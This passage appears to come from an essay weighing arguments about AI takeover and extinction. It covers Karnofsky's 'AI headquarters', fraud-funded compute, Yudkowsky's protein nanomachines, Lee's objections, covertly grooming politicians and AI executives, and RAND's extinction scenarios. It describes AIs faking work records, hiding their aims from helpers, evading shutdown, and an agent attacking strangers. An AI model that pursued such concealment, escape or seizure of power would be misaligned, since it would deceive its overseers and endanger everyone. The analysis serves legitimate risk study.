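Finally, the AIs need somewhere people can't switch them off, which Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters". Allies could rent land and servers in their own names. AIs could also stay on a company's machines and fake the records of their work, so that managers thought the AIs were making money. If AIs were already flying military drones, they might defend a territory themselves or make a deal with a government. Once the headquarters was strong enough, people might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

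### How much depends on a shared aim

By Karnofsky's figures, one copy needs about a tenth of an H100, which would cost roughly $1,750 a year at $2 an hour per chip. If a group of runaway agents earned $275 million a year, which METR's 2024 forecast implies they could take from business email fraud, they could rent enough computing for nearly 160,000 copies. That is as many workers as a very large company has, but only about one two-thousandth of Karnofsky's population of 300 million. Nearly all of that population would therefore have to be AIs that companies were running for their customers, and those AIs would have to join the runaway agents.

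Copies of the same model might join an attack together, because training gave them all the same tendencies. It is less clear that a rival company's models would join. In Anthropic's replays of the GitHub attack, Mythos 5 attacked far more often than three other models. People could defend themselves with any AIs that didn't join. Karnofsky responds that a balance of power between companies doesn't help if the AIs have more in common with each other than with us. He is right about that, but he assumes the AIs do have more in common with each other, rather than arguing for it.

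He also considers a world in which people deliberately create very few human-level AIs, and thinks it might be more dangerous in some ways. A single AI could break into some servers, copy itself, recruit a few people, and rent more machines under their names, with hardly any other AIs competing for the space. To a cloud company, this might look like a small group of traders testing strategies. In that world, one hostile AI would be enough, because its copies would presumably share its aim. But it would have to grow from a few copies to millions unnoticed, and in tests so far, models have been relatively weak at copying themselves.

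### A few helpers and a laboratory

In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence might not need a large population, and that a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough.

Yudkowsky described one way this might work in a 2022 essay. An AI emails designs to companies that make proteins to order, then gets someone who doesn't know what the proteins are for to mix them. The mixture forms tiny machines, which build better machines. In this story, the AI barely has to persuade anyone and never needs a factory with a permit.

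Nobody has built machines like these, and nobody knows whether any intelligence could design them without years of experiments. Cells grow at the same speed however fast an AI thinks, and two assistants working at human speed can run only so many experiments a week. In his 2016 talk, published on his website Idle Words, Cegłowski similarly argued that people who expect an AI to improve itself very quickly have to believe that it could redesign itself without relearning everything at human speed.

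Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind an AI far cleverer than the mid-2025 models, perhaps working with trained assistants, so the trial in which those models gave novices little measurable help with laboratory work doesn't refute their claim. The claim depends almost entirely on what a superintelligence could design, and we have no superintelligence to study.

### Hawking's cat

In his best-known objection, Cegłowski argued that an AI on a server would have to talk to people to get what it wanted. He compared it to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could study cats for years and predict what his own would do, but he couldn't talk it into the carrier if it didn't want to get in. Cegłowski added that Einstein, who could use his hands, might not have done much better, because strength and claws would decide the contest.

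The New Atlantis' *AI Can't Beat Stupid* makes a similar complaint. It compares the AI to a frail villain who depends on an army of conspirators, and says people who predict an apocalypse overrate raw intelligence.

Hawking could have asked someone else to pick up the cat. He got a great deal done in the physical world through his assistants and nurses. An AI would also have billions of people to choose from, and people understand language much better than cats do. The example is more convincing when an AI needs one particular person, such as a security officer who can refuse to open a door. If that officer refuses and nobody else has the key, even a brilliant argument may not get the door open.

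### How persuasive would it have to be?

Even a very clever AI can fail if it can act only through a narrow channel of communication. A chess program far better than any human would lose to a mediocre opponent if it could use only half its pieces. Similarly, an AI that exchanges a few hundred words with somebody learns little about them and can offer them nothing but more words. Human persuaders often succeed because they can offer something else, as a car dealer offers a test drive or an employer offers a salary. Very few prisoners persuade their guards to let them out, even though they can talk to them for years.

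How much harm an AI could do through communication alone depends on how persuasive it is. An ordinary salesman can sell a car to someone who already wants one. The most charismatic leaders can get followers to give up their careers, or their lives, for a cause. An AI might go further by being as persuasive as such a leader in millions of separate conversations, with different arguments for each person. Something like hypnosis would be more powerful still, and the most extreme case would be a sequence of words that could make anybody do anything.

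In the trials, current models were at least as persuasive as skilled professionals in short text conversations, but no trial has come close to testing whether an AI could inspire the devotion a cult leader does. Tailoring arguments to each person added very little in the British trials, which is some reason to doubt that millions of personal conversations would be much more powerful than a good speech. The evidence for anything like mind control is even weaker. Hypnosis seems to work only on people who are willing to go along with it. The brain may also be too unpredictable, and a conversation may reveal too little about it, for anyone to find words that would control a person.

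### A trillion dollars and nowhere to build

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, answered Karnofsky in a comment under one of his own articles. He assumed for the sake of argument that the AI had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million online workers, and asked how it would use them to build an army.

In most of the developed world, an AI would need a permit to build a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. Skilled workers would realise what they were building, and some of them would report it. On a deserted Pacific island, the AI would first have to build a port and an airport, which might take years, and the American government would probably notice the deliveries. Small workshops around the world could make plenty of rifles, but Lee thinks a global war would also require much larger weapons.

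Another comment on the same page applies this to the European conquest of North America, which people often cite as a case of a more advanced group defeating a less advanced one. The Europeans brought guns, but if they had arrived without modern tools or weapons, they would have needed decades to make any.

Lee's objection works well against a robot army but less well against Karnofsky's other suggestions, which include biological weapons and hacking enough computer systems to disable everyone else's equipment. One reader pointed out that an AI controlling an Amazon warehouse could send almost anything anywhere without conspirators, because the staff already follow the computer's packing instructions. Someone replied that it was hard to see how an AI would get from there to ruling the world, and nobody in the discussion worked out the remaining steps.

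Lee accepts that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and essential infrastructure. That would help, but companies would have to give up much of the money they expect to make from AI in the physical world.

The 2024 article *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* questioned whether AIs would share a goal. Each customer of an AI company gets a separate copy, so someone threatened by one AI could ask another for help. The article also predicted that people would let software make tactical decisions but keep the strategic ones, as a passenger in a self-driving taxi still chooses the destination.

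Some of Lee's argument is now out of date. He wrote that ChatGPT's personality reset at the start of every conversation, but chatbots now have memories, and the Mythos 5 agent pursued its attack for 34 hours. He also imagined a chatbot for scientists that suggested hacking into someone's data centre, and he saw no reason anyone would give it the power to do that. Two years later, AISI gave agents open internet access because it had a reason to, and some of them attacked strangers. Lee's point about asking another AI for help has held up better, since Demir used Claude to check Mythos 5's code.

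People may also find it hard to keep making strategic decisions themselves. A reader replied to Lee that a company or an army that let AI decide would beat one that waited for people to understand each recommendation. If that is right, nobody would have to trick managers into handing over control.

### Winning over a few powerful people

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* answers the argument about narrow channels by saying that an AI wouldn't have to control everyone's mind if it could choose some ambitious people and help them take over a country. Hitler and Lenin took over countries without an AI, so we know that it is possible. Dictators can then order their subjects to build whatever they need, as Stalin did to get an atomic bomb.

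One objection is that dictators were lucky, because a war or a depression gave them an opening they couldn't have arranged. According to the essay, an AI could wait for a crisis, as Lenin did, while backing many people at once and concentrating on those who made progress. In the essay's view, the most obvious people to win over are the heads of AI companies. Programmers worldwide use these companies' models to write code, so a company that served the AI's aims could slip spyware into a vast amount of software. It could also talk to its hundreds of millions of users.

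Backing many people at once also makes exposure more likely. As a made-up example, suppose an AI secretly helps 50 politicians, each with a 1 per cent chance of taking power and a 5 per cent chance of exposing the arrangement. The chance that at least one takes power is about 39 per cent, but the chance that at least one exposes the arrangement is about 92 per cent. The AI could lower the risk of exposure by never telling the politicians what it wanted, so that they saw it only as a very good adviser.

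An adviser's power is also easy to lose. Rasputin had great influence over the last Russian tsar and his wife, who believed he could help their sick son. He couldn't give orders to the army, and in December 1916 a group of aristocrats murdered him. The head of an AI company has a board, a security team and engineers who would have to write the spyware, and any of them could object. A politician who came to power with an AI's help could switch to another company's model.

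A few powerful people could probably do far more for an AI than a million ordinary users could, but the AI would need those few to keep supporting it and everyone else to keep obeying them. There is no evidence yet that any AI has tried to gain power this way. The possibility matters even for an AI that only answers questions, because presidents and chief executives can consult chatbots.

A commenter on the essay asks what an AI would do with this power if it still needed people to keep civilisation running. Someone replies that the AI would convince everyone it was safe, speed up the spread of robots that could run everything without people, and only then take over.

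### RAND looks for a way to kill everyone

In 2025 the research organisation RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they counted only the death of every human being as extinction.

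Vermeer's team began with nuclear war. The nine nuclear-armed countries have more than 12,000 warheads. The team concluded that even if an AI launched them all, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave some people alive. The fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

Disease worried the team more. A germ that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave over 800,000, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent. No single disease is likely to do that, but the team thought somebody could probably design a combination of germs that came close to killing everyone infected. The AI would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off when they heard about the outbreak.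 The team couldn't decide whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but didn't rule it out.

The third scenario was deliberate global heating. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's yearly plastic production, could make the whole planet too hot for people. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat", and therefore a possible exception to the team's hypothesis. But according to the report, it isn't clear what an AI would contribute.

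In that scenario, the AI would find it very hard to keep its stockpile secret. In 2018 scientists noticed about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, and others later traced much of it to eastern China. If an AI secretly stockpiled 300 million tonnes of an equally detectable gas, a leak of one part in 20,000 each year could reveal it.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things in any of these scenarios, and that its plan would fail if it lacked even one:

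| What the AI would need | Why |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | None of the scenarios could happen by accident |
| Control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants | Somebody or something has to make and spread what kills people |
| The ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it is doing | Other people would stop it if they found out in time |
| The ability to keep going without people to maintain it | It would have to find and kill the survivors after society collapsed |

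The study examines three methods separately, so it doesn't show that every method would fail. It acknowledges that an AI could combine them, for example by using nuclear weapons on places that had escaped a disease. An attack that failed to cause extinction could still kill billions of people, far more than the highest band of harm requires.

### Control first, extinction later

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that a superintelligence needn't restrict itself to methods that three researchers had thought of. But its main argument was that taking control comes first. Conquerors rarely kill everyone, but once they have taken control, they can do what they like for as long as they keep it.

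Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, which had nine million people, surrendered soon afterwards, so the deaths that led directly to the surrender came to about one inhabitant in 8,000. An AI that took control by killing a similar share of people would then have unlimited time to cause extinction, if that were its goal, and by then nobody would be able to stop it.

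This is a good objection to treating extinction as a single attack, because an AI that already ruled wouldn't have to hide chemical plants from inspectors. In Rwanda, people with machetes killed on an enormous scale because the government wanted them to. However, the German army had already been fighting in the Netherlands for four days when Germany bombed Rotterdam and threatened to bomb other cities. Rotterdam shows that a ruler can take control without killing many people, but not that somebody without an army can do it.

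A commenter complained that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only whether an AI could kill everyone. The complaint is partly fair, because the Observatory was more concerned with whether an AI could take power.

"Loss of control" can also mean something much less permanent. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. An incident that engineers ended within a day could meet that definition, whereas the Observatory means a loss of control that people might never reverse.

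### Why an AI would still need people

If an AI killed everyone tomorrow, power stations would soon start shutting down because nobody would be operating them or delivering fuel. Data centres have backup generators, but often only enough diesel for a day or two.

A few servers with solar panels and batteries could last much longer. If one in ten broke each year, about 12 per cent would still work after 20 years. But the AI couldn't easily replace them. The most advanced chips come mostly from factories in Taiwan. Those factories depend on machines that only one Dutch company makes, and that company depends on thousands of suppliers. To survive, the AI would have to rebuild this supply chain, or invent a simpler way to make chips, before its last servers failed.

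This wouldn't deter an AI that didn't care about surviving. It could still kill a great many people, but it might stop working before it found the last survivors, so RAND's fourth requirement applies to it too.

An AI that ruled people instead of killing them would still have them to do the maintenance. Power workers in occupied countries have generally kept the electricity running, since they and their families needed it too. An engineer who replaces a cable doesn't have to support the AI or even know that it is in charge. In principle, workers could all refuse at once, but anyone who expects the others to keep working has little to gain by refusing and could lose their job or be punished.

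Until an AI has that kind of power, its dependence on people limits it considerably. It can't punish anyone for switching it off, and a handful of staff can do so, as AISI's did within an hour of an alert. A single escape could still be enough, even if people had caught a dangerous AI many times before. But each attempt they notice gives them a chance to improve their defences.

### What more robots would change

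Lee pointed out that few if any robots could repair overhead power lines, drive delivery trucks or replace failing servers. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that software now limits robots more than hardware does, and that the longer AI takes to become very clever, the more robots there will be for it to use. It might take them over by hacking or social engineering, or companies might give it control of them.

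Robots could make an AI more dangerous well before they made it independent. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) note that the world already has millions of robots, if self-driving cars and drones count, and warn that these could be "a software update away" from serving an attacker. In one of their scenarios, hijacked vehicles and drones attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, where about a million people live or work, and block the emergency services. Such an attack requires machines that can move and crash, which are much easier to build than machines that can repair a transformer.

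Vermeer and colleagues are most concerned about robots that combine mobility, skilful hands and enough onboard computing to act without a distant server. These robots could do repairs as well as damage. If they took over most maintenance work, fewer people would know how to do it, so an attack would be harder to recover from. People could also lose their best means of stopping a hostile AI, since it would no longer depend on them to keep running.

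They suggest building robots for specialised jobs, so that a machine that cleans floors can't also drive a truck, and banning civilian robots with the riskiest combinations of abilities. A reader of Lee's article proposed letting repair robots take orders only from someone on site. Another reader objected that it would be hard to check whether a robot was secretly online, while anyone can see whether it has hands. Either rule would be expensive, and a country that ignored it could gain an advantage over others.

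### Which premises fail at each level of access

Karnofsky wrote about online agents, so some of his premises don't hold for an AI with less access. The table also includes RAND's requirement that the AI be able to survive without people.

| Premise | Answer-only system | Messaging system | Online agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can do a skilled remote worker's job | Fails, because it can only advise | Fails, except for correspondence | Not yet true, but agents are improving quickly |
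| Many copies work together | Fails unless users carry messages | Possible | Possible, and has happened briefly |
| It has money | Fails unless a user provides it | Fails unless a helper provides it | Possible, but earnings so far are small |
| It has human helpers | Only among people who come to it | It can look for them | It can look for them and pay them |
| It has property safe from shutdown | Fails unless a user provides it | Fails unless a helper provides it | Possible, but unproven on a large scale |
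| It can survive without people | Fails | Fails | Fails until robots can maintain power and chips |

Giving an AI more access doesn't give it a hostile aim. The Mythos 5 agent used harmful means to reach a goal that people had set, which is worrying but isn't an attempt to overthrow anyone.

To defeat or kill humanity, an answer-only system would need a very powerful user, or a user who acted on a dangerous answer without understanding it. Its copies couldn't contact each other, but they might arrive at the same plan separately, as two friends who lose each other in a strange city might both go to the main station. A messaging system could look for a powerful person itself, but it would still depend on that person for money and machines.

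For an online agent, most of the premises are unproven rather than false. It can't survive without us until it has robots, but it doesn't need them to take control while people still do the maintenance. It also wouldn't have to build all the robots itself, because companies already want to make and sell them.
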